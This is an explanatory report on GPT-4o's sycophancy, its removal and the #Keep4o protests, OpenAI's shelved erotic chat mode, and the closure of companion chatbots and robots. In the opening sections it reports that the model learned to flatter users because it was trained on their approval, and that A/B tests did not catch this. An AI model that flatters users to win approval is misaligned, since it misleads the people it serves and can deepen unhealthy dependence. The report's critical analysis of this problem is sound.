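It is well established that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on user approval, since both the company and people who worked on the model say so. It is fairly well established that this made HH more sycophantic, since the teams that examined it afterward concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, writing that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings rather than the other changes.

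Approval differs from retention, though, because someone can press thumbs-up and never return. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI used return visits as a reward signal.

Retention became a factor later, when OpenAI chose which version to release. The employees' account is close to the best kind of evidence for a commercial cause, but it is testimony, not a company record. HH had also won on preference, and OpenAI might have released it for that reason alone. An internal record may still become public. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on topics including how it keeps users engaged and sycophancy in its models, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

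Training probably shaped the model more than the final choice of version did, because training adjusts the model on a huge number of scored replies, while the final choice was between a handful of finished versions. The choice still mattered because it was the last chance to stop HH from being released. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on much the same user reactions that OpenAI had trained on, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. Model Behavior's reviewers were judging tone, so their disagreement was more informative than another good score from users.

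The two problems also need different solutions, because OpenAI can give user approval less weight in training and still choose the most habit-forming candidate at the end.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two statements OpenAI promised a number of changes:

- It would treat problems of behavior, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
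- It would add tests for sycophancy and check more thoroughly whether its models followed the Model Spec.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a new version before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.
- It would revise its use of feedback to favor long-term satisfaction, and let users choose from several default personalities.

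The promise to block releases addresses the mistake most directly. But the reviewers still have no veto, because managers decide whether a concern is serious enough to block a release. OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, but it did not promise to stop training on users' clicks. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than a click on one reply, but a person attached to a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time.

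There are some small signs that OpenAI followed through. On May 12 it published a note about a minor change to GPT-4o's instructions for when to make images. In June it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI responded quickly, but only after the model had reached users.

### The "Code Orange" memo

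According to Quartz, OpenAI ranks its emergencies by color, from yellow through orange to red. In spring 2025 it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and put more resources into reducing it. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions.

In October OpenAI declared another "Code Orange", this time about growth. Turley told all employees that the company was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

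OpenAI could meet a target like that without flattering anyone, by making the chatbot faster or more reliable, and that same month it reported a 65% reduction in GPT-5 replies that broke its mental health guidelines. But Turley had linked the weak growth to the safer model, and the measure he wanted to raise was closely related to the one HH had done so well on. OpenAI also badly needed the growth. By then it had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centers and other infrastructure, and investors valued it at $500 billion.

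In December Altman declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model. Schechner and colleagues report that in his memo he asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on those signals and could now benefit from using them. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. But OpenAI had expert reviewers in April too. The new test for sycophancy will help only if a bad result can outweigh strong daily user numbers.

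## ChatGPT after August 2025: GPT-4o is withdrawn and an erotic mode is shelved

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive had called ChatGPT's default model too sycophantic. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the company withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back for paying users and then retired it. In the same period, it announced, delayed and then shelved a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

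### GPT-4o is removed and restored

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and made it the default in place of GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). At the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Most users could no longer select GPT-4o, and they had almost no time to prepare.

The company may have expected the usual complaints about a new version. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) reports that when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, users complained mostly about accuracy and cost. This time people wrote that they had lost a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of users posted petitions and testimonials within hours. Many protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend."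 Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and restored GPT-4o as a legacy option.

OpenAI gave subscribers access to GPT-4o again, whereas Luka had given the same kind of legacy access to its older customers in 2023. The model came back "for a fee", as the Guardian put it, so a style of conversation that had been free for more than a year now cost money, as romance did on Replika. OpenAI does not seem to have planned this, because it first tried to get rid of GPT-4o altogether, then gave it back to the complaining customers who could cancel a subscription. There are no public figures on how many people subscribed to get it back.

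*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, records users' complaints that ChatGPT had not been the same since GPT-4o was restored. It also describes users' attempts to transfer a companion's personality to GPT-5.

Users soon had more reason to be suspicious. On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), whichever model the user had picked. On September 27, Nick Turley confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it just when they became upset.

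This seems to fit OpenAI's stated safety aims better than an attempt to make money, because it annoyed the subscribers the company had just placated. Wu quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o.

### The retirement and the reasons for it

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

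The 0.1% figure makes the group still using GPT-4o sound smaller than it was. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day, and that total includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays (an invented figure), then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI was also moving some emotional conversations to other models, which may have discouraged people from using GPT-4o. Even at 2%, though, most companies would retire a product with so few users.

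OpenAI gave no cost figures. A model with few users is relatively expensive to run because some chips have to stay ready for it even when nobody is using it. But OpenAI kept selling versions of GPT-4o to developers through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. On February 17 it removed the developers' copy of the version used in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still on sale dated from November 2024, according to Wu. Users with some technical skill could therefore still use a version of GPT-4o, though not quite the one they had been talking to.

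The announcement gave no safety or legal reason, although OpenAI had grounds for both. In November 2025, an employee who posts as "roon" had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and expressed hope that it would die soon. By March 2026, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI listed the lawsuits among its top business risks in a document for investors. One lawsuit came from the family of a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model.

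OpenAI would have helped the plaintiffs by saying that it was retiring GPT-4o because the model was unsafe, so its silence about safety is poor evidence that safety played no part. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the reasons for 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with chatbots, and it lists GPT-4o's August removal under product development. But the classification is based on company statements and news coverage, so it reflects what OpenAI was willing to say in public.

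OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, an improvement on August. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced people's feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. But the retirement fell on the eve of Valentine's Day, and the Guardian reports that some users took the date as mockery. OpenAI was not unusually careless. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) wrote in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed a way for users' relationships with chatbots to end.

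### What people wrote under #Keep4o

Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes. They found attachment to GPT-4o in 402 posts (27%), including grief and descriptions of the model as a companion. They also found dependence on GPT-4o as a work tool in 192 posts (13%), and 93 posts expressed both. One person called the model a partner in their creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. More than half the posts fitted none of the ten themes.

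Lai also asked why grief and annoyance had turned into organized protest. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the company's decisions (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Among the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", just over half made such demands, though Lai treats this as only suggestive because the sample is so small. The main result is less surprising than it may sound, since complaining about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

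Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, sorted them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes. Each post could be counted under up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
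|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

So attachment was the most common reason, but most people who gave a reason did not mention it.

Only 2% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai also noticed this lack of discussion and suggests that people saw their companion as inseparable from the model, so they couldn't move it to another one. One person wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". A more mundane explanation is that people who had moved to another chatbot stopped posting under the hashtag.

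Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February rather than in August, even though few users still chose it by then. A small group can write many posts. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged ten posts each, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts.

Naito compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, nearly all of them on X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes this to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but did not measure that tendency. The two samples may instead have come from different kinds of users, and the English one contained more jokes and memes that were hard to classify. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which may partly explain why the English figure is higher than Lai's 27%.

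None of these studies can measure what share of GPT-4o's users were attached to it, because people who did not mind losing it had little reason to post.

### Whether newer models showed less empathy

Many of the protesters said the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. A clinical psychologist designed the scripts, each with ten user messages. In one, a teenager wants an AI friend. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models, and another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

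| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing and responding to a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognizing that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional.

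Individual scripts produced much larger gaps. When a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.6.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in caution for a loss of empathy. This is possible, but their test was a poor way to find out. The median empathy score was 9 for all three models, so an especially warm model had little room to stand out. The scores followed a clinical definition of empathy, and users may have been missing something else, such as playfulness or flattery. Each script also started a new conversation, whereas many #Keep4o users had months of shared history with the model.

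The choice of models is also a problem. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and if the study used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, that version lacked the spring 2025 updates that OpenAI itself found too flattering.

The results on crises are more useful because they are relevant to whether GPT-4o was safe to keep. They suggest that a model can sound as caring as its successors but be much worse at noticing that a child is in danger.

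### Reactions to GPT-5 and to Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

De Freitas and colleagues later extended their research on Replika to the launch of GPT-5. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), the combined work covers 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. After both the Replika change and the GPT-5 launch, people posted more negatively, wrote more about loss and more often wanted the old version back.

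Replika's users reacted more strongly than ChatGPT's. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), which summarizes the research, reports that the removal of erotic roleplay from Replika produced more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more statements that the companion was completely gone. After both changes, signs of poor mental health and a longing for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. In the surveys, ChatGPT's users ranked it below all their human relationships, whereas Replika's users had ranked theirs above most of them.

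Luka sold Replika as a companion, so its users were probably more likely to be attached to it than ChatGPT's were. But Luka also left its customers for seven weeks with companions that turned them down, while OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Many people who post about ChatGPT also use it for work, and their posts lower the average level of grief even if attached users grieve just as much.

Even if ChatGPT users react less strongly on average than Replika users, the reaction can involve more people. Half of Replika's roughly 2 million users would be a million people, the same number as 1% of every 100 million ChatGPT users.

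A study by Do and colleagues found signs of distress across a wider range of products. They analyzed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each of 19 changes. To account for wider trends, they also tracked forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these effects were larger when a change cut off part of the relationship or when the company gave users little help with the transition. However, the researchers included a change only if it ended access altogether or had already provoked complaints, so an ordinary update would probably do less harm.

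### The plan for erotic chat

In October 2025, two months after the #Keep4o protests began, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations starting in December. He wrote that the aim was to "treat adult users like adults".

Altman had not told his employees beforehand. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on well-being, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Altman defended the plan by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

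The plan covered text but not images, voice or video, so it was narrower than much of the attention it received suggested. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the output smut rather than pornography.

OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and all eight members objected to erotic chat. They warned that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it planned to go ahead. OpenAI employees also raised concerns, including compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships.

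### Age checks and training data

Altman had spoken of limiting the erotic mode to verified adults, but OpenAI planned to rely on software that predicts whether a user is a minor rather than on strict identity checks. At one point, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so about 12 million could have had access to the erotic mode, though many would never have tried to use it. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, gives an error rate of about 10% of users, which may also count adults mistaken for minors. OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

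OpenAI would have needed an error rate under 1% to bring the number of misclassified minors below a million. It could have lowered the rate by treating every doubtful user as a minor, but then more adults would have had to prove their age. Misclassified minors are also harder to detect than misclassified adults, who will complain, because a teenager taken for an adult has every reason to keep quiet.

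The other technical problem was training. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. The Next Web reports that models trained on data that included sexual material also produced scenarios involving illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out. This is probably because refusal is learned and not a separate switch, so training that weakens it for permitted requests can also weaken it for forbidden ones.

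### The indefinite halt and what followed

OpenAI moved the launch of the erotic mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, it postponed the feature again, saying it had other work that was a higher priority for more users. On March 26, it said the plan was on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* gives the project's reported name as "Citron mode".

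OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Its advisers had similar worries in January.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had also objected, seeing a "relatively small upside" in the feature and asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for it. The halt was part of a wider retreat from side projects. In the same week, OpenAI said it would close Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the income it brought in.

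OpenAI has not formally cancelled the plan. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that the feature had never launched and had no release date. ChatGPT still restricted explicit requests, the article said, but could discuss sexual health and relationships.

In August 2026, OpenAI began releasing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and also using its age prediction to try to enroll young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). A teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult stays on the ordinary version. Even teenagers who are identified correctly may not be protected well enough. In October, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety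 group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Adult choice and continuity against dependence and harm

People can defend keeping GPT-4o without believing that a chatbot is a friend. Its remaining users were paying for it, and some had built their work around it. Others said it had helped them with anxiety or depression. Sudden withdrawal can itself do harm. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes distress after losing this kind of support as a potentially expected response and a matter of consumer protection. OpenAI could have closed GPT-4o to new users, kept it for existing ones and continued to send dangerous conversations to a better model.

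The case for retiring GPT-4o is that it may have served its most attached users worst. It missed signs of danger that a newer model caught. OpenAI had also trained it partly on user approval, which partly explains why people prefer it. Naito adds that delay makes the problem worse, because a model becomes harder to change, even for safety, as users' attachment to it grows.

Much of this disagreement is about how far to trust users' judgment that GPT-4o was good for them. Users know things about their lives that no test measures, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues found that people can enjoy a chatbot that does them no measurable good. Between August and February, OpenAI could have gathered better evidence than the protests or the usage figures by asking GPT-4o subscribers to volunteer for a trial in which some kept the model and others moved to GPT-5.

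Adult choice is a stronger argument for erotic chat. Erotic fiction is legal for adults in many countries, and refusing to write it prevents no obvious harm for most of them. The council's concern about dependence had more to do with OpenAI's plan to offer it in a chatbot that people already talked to about their loneliness and personal problems. Much as Luka had moved romance into Blush, OpenAI could have offered a separate tool for erotic fiction, with no memory and no continuing character. This would have given adults much of what Altman promised with less risk of dependence, although it would still have needed reliable age checks.

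### Commercial pressure in both directions

Subscribers and the need for growth both pushed OpenAI to make ChatGPT more intimate. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after paying customers complained, and it says their feedback directly shaped the personality of later models. According to The Decoder's summary, Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

Altman announced the erotic mode in the same month as the "Code Orange" memo on growth, and he planned to launch it in December, just before the memo's deadline for gaining more daily users. The timing also suggests a link between the two, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI connected them.

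By March 2026, OpenAI faced pressure against the erotic mode from investors and lawsuits. The investors who objected were thinking about money, as Altman was, but they expected erotic chat to bring in little. It could also have put off the business customers OpenAI was courting. The lawsuits made any feature that might deepen users' attachment riskier for the company, as lawsuits had for Character.AI.

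It is uncertain how much the investors' objections mattered. The account comes from two unnamed people, and the problems with age checks and training might have stopped the launch anyway. The advisers' opposition clearly wasn't enough alone, since OpenAI heard it in January and still intended to launch the feature in early March. OpenAI stopped only when the feature was also proving hard to build and to justify to investors.

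OpenAI retreated from erotic chat, but ChatGPT is no less intimate in other ways. Users can now choose a friendly style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Of the kinds of intimacy OpenAI considered in these months, it kept adjustable warmth, which is the easiest to sell. OpenAI can offer it without running an old model or checking anyone's age, and it is unlikely to embarrass investors.

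## Companion products that could not pay their way

Some companies that run short of money close their chatbots or look for different customers instead of making the chatbots more intimate.

### Soulmate

After Replika blocked erotic roleplay in February 2023, some of its users moved to Soulmate, a smaller app with text chat and voice calls. Some stayed even after Replika restored the feature. In September, they learned they had a week left with their companions. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that the company that owned Soulmate had changed hands and was closing the app, apparently for business reasons. The article draws on interviews by Insider and gives no further detail.

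Soulmate had only a few thousand active users. If 5,000 people had each paid $10 a month, the app would have taken in $600,000 a year before app store fees, enough to cover a few salaries. It served customers whom Replika had turned away, but there were probably too few of them to keep it running.

Jaime Banks of Syracuse University, who studies relationships between people and machines, noticed users discussing the shutdown online. She got ethics approval in about 24 hours and posted a request in their forum, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Her 2024 study analyzes the answers 58 users gave to open-ended questions around the time of the shutdown. She drew her themes from the answers rather than testing a theory.

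For most participants, the loss was like a death, and some meant this literally. Syracuse University reports that some compared it to losing a close friend or the love of their life. A few were simply disappointed, according to the university's information school. Participants knew the companion was not a person, but Banks summed up their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

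These answers came from people going through a real loss, whereas De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users to imagine one. But Banks recruited from a forum where upset users had gathered, and she heard from them only around the time of the closure. Her study cannot show how common the grief was or how long it lasted.

Most participants saved their companion's personality to recreate it in another app. According to Lai's summary of the study, people who thought their companion was portable coped by trying to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved as if it had died.

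Al-Sibai describes one user of each kind. Before Soulmate closed, Mike Hepp asked his companion, Sam, a set of questions and used the answers to build a new Sam in an app called Kindroid. In the backstory he wrote for her, a hurricane had destroyed the Soulmate developers' offices. Another user asked her companion, Allur, whether she should copy it to another app, and the chatbot told her not to. She held a farewell ritual the day before the shutdown.

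The #Keep4o protesters, by contrast, hardly discussed alternatives to GPT-4o. Many Soulmate users had already switched apps once, so they knew it was possible. They also had little reason to petition a company that was closing its app, whereas OpenAI still had GPT-4o and could bring it back.

### Pi

Inflection AI designed its chatbot, Pi, as a supportive personal assistant. In *The new Inflection* (March 19, 2024), the company described its mission as creating "a personal intelligence for everyone" and said that millions of people used Pi each week. It also announced that it would now focus on building and adapting models for commercial customers. Two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, were leaving to start a consumer AI division at Microsoft. Most of the staff went to Microsoft too, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft*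 (2024).

Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, so it was not a small company that had run out of options. Robison (2024) puts its value at $4 billion in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*. Microsoft paid roughly $650 million for access to Inflection's models and for legal protections, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

Inflection said it turned to business customers because other companies could not reproduce Pi's style of conversation and kept asking for its technology. It did not say that Pi was losing money, but it gave no figure for income from Pi's users, and a startup with a profitable consumer product would have had less reason to turn to businesses. The founders may also have wanted Microsoft's resources.

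Pi remained available that day. Inflection promised "no immediate changes" to the service and, for the longer term, "ongoing access to great AI experiences", but did not commit to keeping Pi. Most of the people who had made Pi were gone, and the company now put other customers ahead of Pi's users. Do and colleagues list Pi among the 19 platforms where they found that a company's decision had disrupted relationships with an AI.

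### Moxie

Moxie was a robot, about a foot tall, for children of roughly 5 to 10. Its maker, Embodied, said at the 2020 launch that the robot would promote "social, emotional, and cognitive development" through play, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. In the magazine's view, a social robot needed a better long-term business case than becoming a child's best friend.

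Moxie launched at $1,499, including a year's subscription that would normally cost $59.99 a month, according to The Robot Report. The subscription paid for the cloud computing that the robot used to recognize speech. Paolo Pirjanian, the chief executive of Embodied, which made Moxie, admitted to Fortune (2021) that 90% of people could not afford it. By the following year Embodied had cut the price to $1,000 plus $39 a month, according to Fortune (2022), and the robot later sold for $799.

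A subscription to Embodied's robot cost families $39 a month on top of the price of the robot, or $468 a year, nearly seven times the price of Replika's annual plan in 2023. Even so, Embodied struggled to make money, according to a passage from MIT Technology Review that Longreads (2026) reproduces. Each price cut reduced its earnings per sale, but the company still had to pay for servers for every robot in use. The robot's purpose may also have limited Embodied's income, because a family had less reason to keep subscribing once their child had learned the social skills or turned 11.

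In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing. Its *Closing FAQs* explained that the lead investor had withdrawn from a critical funding round at the last minute. The company's robot, Moxie, relied on its servers and would probably stop working within days. Repairs, warranties and the parents' app would also end. Embodied could not afford refunds, but said that if it managed to sell the business, it would try to prioritize people who had bought a robot in the past 30 days. It called the announcement "a courtesy" because its terms of service let it stop without notice.

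The company also supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. "I don't want her to leave," one child said in a TikTok video that Longreads quotes, and a parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that some parents offered to pay much higher subscriptions. These offers suggest that Embodied could have charged its most committed families more, but they don't show that enough families would have paid to keep the servers running.

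Embodied had told customers it could not replicate its cloud services locally, but before the servers closed, it released software that let families run Moxie from home. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, the company set January 30 as the latest date for the shutdown and warned parents to install an update before then. It had no staff to help them, so it sent them to a Reddit forum.

*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Embodied's messages and users' reactions online, and concluded that the company had left parents to handle both the technical work and their children's feelings. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls the home software damage control. That seems a little harsh, since the software let technically able families keep the robot, but Embodied could have prepared it years earlier, while the company still had support staff.

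Yang and colleagues also showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children's reactions and asked who was responsible for their distress. Participants named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Several said a company selling a friend to children has a duty to manage its finances well, but participants were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have to continue after the company closed. Their most common design suggestion was a robot that works offline. The researchers had picked clips of distressed children, which probably made participants more inclined to blame someone. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes insurance to pay for keeping the necessary servers running after a company fails.

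### Woebot

Woebot had a much narrower purpose than Replika or Pi. It guided people through conversations about anxiety and other problems, using techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Woebot Health launched it on Facebook Messenger in 2017, the year Replika came out, and raised $8 million in 2018.

In April 2025 Woebot Health emailed users that it would retire its app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). This gave them about two months to prepare, compared with a week for Soulmate's users. Woebot's users could download their conversations until the app closed, and the company promised to anonymize all account data after July 31.

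Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, blamed the therapy chatbot's shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also said that AI is moving faster than the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, can regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). In 2021 the FDA gave the company's postpartum depression treatment a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review of a promising device, but the maker still has to show that the device is safe and effective.

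Woebot's purpose therefore brought costs that a friendship app can avoid. A company may need clinical trials and the FDA's permission to sell a chatbot that it says treats depression, but it usually needs neither if it calls the chatbot a caring friend, even if depressed people use it in much the same way. Luka, for example, advertised that Replika could calm anxiety and teach coping skills, but did not sell it as a medical treatment.

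Darcy's explanation is plausible, but a founder has reason to blame regulation rather than weak demand. Figures on what Woebot earned and what trials would have cost would make the explanation easier to judge.

Not all of these closures were about money. Joe Braidwood launched a therapy chatbot called Yara AI in 2024 but shut it down because he decided it was too dangerous, as Lazzaro reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025).

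### Xingye, Talkie and Maoxiang

By mid-2024, nearly all of the "six tigers", China's most prominent AI startups, had entered the companion app market, according to KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype*, an English version of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. A year later, almost half of their products had faded. StepFun had essentially closed its app, Maopaoya, by December 2024. Zhipu AI's AiU and Moonshot AI's virtual pet, Ohai, also ended because of regulation or weak income.

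MiniMax, another of these startups, makes Xingye for users in China and Talkie for users abroad. Xingye's main rival is ByteDance's Maoxiang. Users of both apps design characters and act out stories with them, so the apps are closer in purpose to Character.AI than to Replika. Caixin Global's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) calls ByteDance's app BagelBell. BagelBell is probably Maoxiang, because both outlets name ByteDance's app and Xingye as market leaders.

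| iPhone users in China | January 2025 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang, monthly downloads | 2.64 million | 610,000 | −77% |
| Maoxiang, daily users | 590,000 | 490,000 | −17% |
| Xingye, monthly downloads | 4.86 million | 930,000 | −81% |

Downloads fell much faster than use. Caixin Global reports that BagelBell and Xingye each lost a little more than 12% of their monthly users in the year to June 2025. Companies had used heavy advertising to get downloads, and one leading app cut its marketing budget by nearly 90%. The collapse in downloads probably exaggerates how much interest people had lost.

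The advertising had never paid for itself. 36Kr reports that one top app took in $400,000 to $500,000 a month from users, while one product spent at least $10 million a quarter on marketing. 36Kr names neither, so the figures may come from different companies, but if they describe the same app, it was spending about seven or eight times what its users paid. An employee said that marketing once raised the share of users who returned the next day to 50%, but it soon fell back to 20% or 30%.

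Companies tried adding paid features, with limited effect. One such feature ended the losses in the invented break-even example, but this only works if people care enough about the chatbot to pay more. In the first half of 2024, Chinese users opened the main companion apps on fewer than five days a month, far less often than Americans visited Character.AI's website in 2025. 36Kr attributes the weak loyalty partly to the models, which failed to retain earlier conversations and gave contradictory replies.

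Some companies then shrank their teams but kept the apps running. One of the six tigers laid off most of the staff who ran and monetized its companion app, keeping only a small group for basic maintenance. The app had been among the top three in its category a year earlier. Users kept their characters but could expect few improvements.

Chinese regulators made the business harder. In June 2025 they took down Zhumengdao, an app from the publisher China Literature, over suggestive content involving minors. Other companies responded with crude filters. One team banned the Chinese word for "take off", so a user who mentioned taking off a hat could have the conversation blocked or lose their account. China also has rules specifically for humanlike chatbots, which make compliance more work.

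At least one app in the same market, HiWaifu, reportedly became profitable within its first year because it had a small team and spent little on marketing. It earned more than $2.8 million in 2024. Its founder found that realistic human images brought in more money than anime-style ones.

Some of 36Kr's figures may be unreliable. It reports 233 million monthly users for Character.AI, more than ten times the company's usual count, and wrongly says that Google acquired the company. The figures for Chinese apps also date from 2025, and the market may have changed since.

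### Whether keeping the original purpose made failure more likely

If Darcy's account is right, Woebot's purpose made its business harder. Moxie's purpose may have done the same, since Embodied could not sell romance to children and the children outgrew the robot. But in 2022 a 30-year-old with depression and no friends wrote to the company that "Moxie keeps me going". A robot for lonely adults might have kept subscribers longer, but Embodied would have had to build a very different product.

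Several other cases suggest that making a product more intimate or more commercial would not have been enough to keep it going. Soulmate already offered romance, but it closed with a few thousand users. Character.AI added advertising, a video feed and in-app purchases, but filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. HiWaifu's success seems to owe at least as much to low spending as to what it sold. Moxie might have survived for a while without changing its purpose if one investor had not withdrawn.

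A handful of failures cannot settle whether changing purpose helps a companion product survive, partly because products that close early have had less time to change. Suppose that every product has a 10% chance each year of changing its purpose, and that the change has no effect on survival. Of the products that last two years, 19% will have changed by the end, compared with 57% of those that last eight years. Someone comparing the two groups could easily mistake this difference for evidence that changing purpose helps a product survive.

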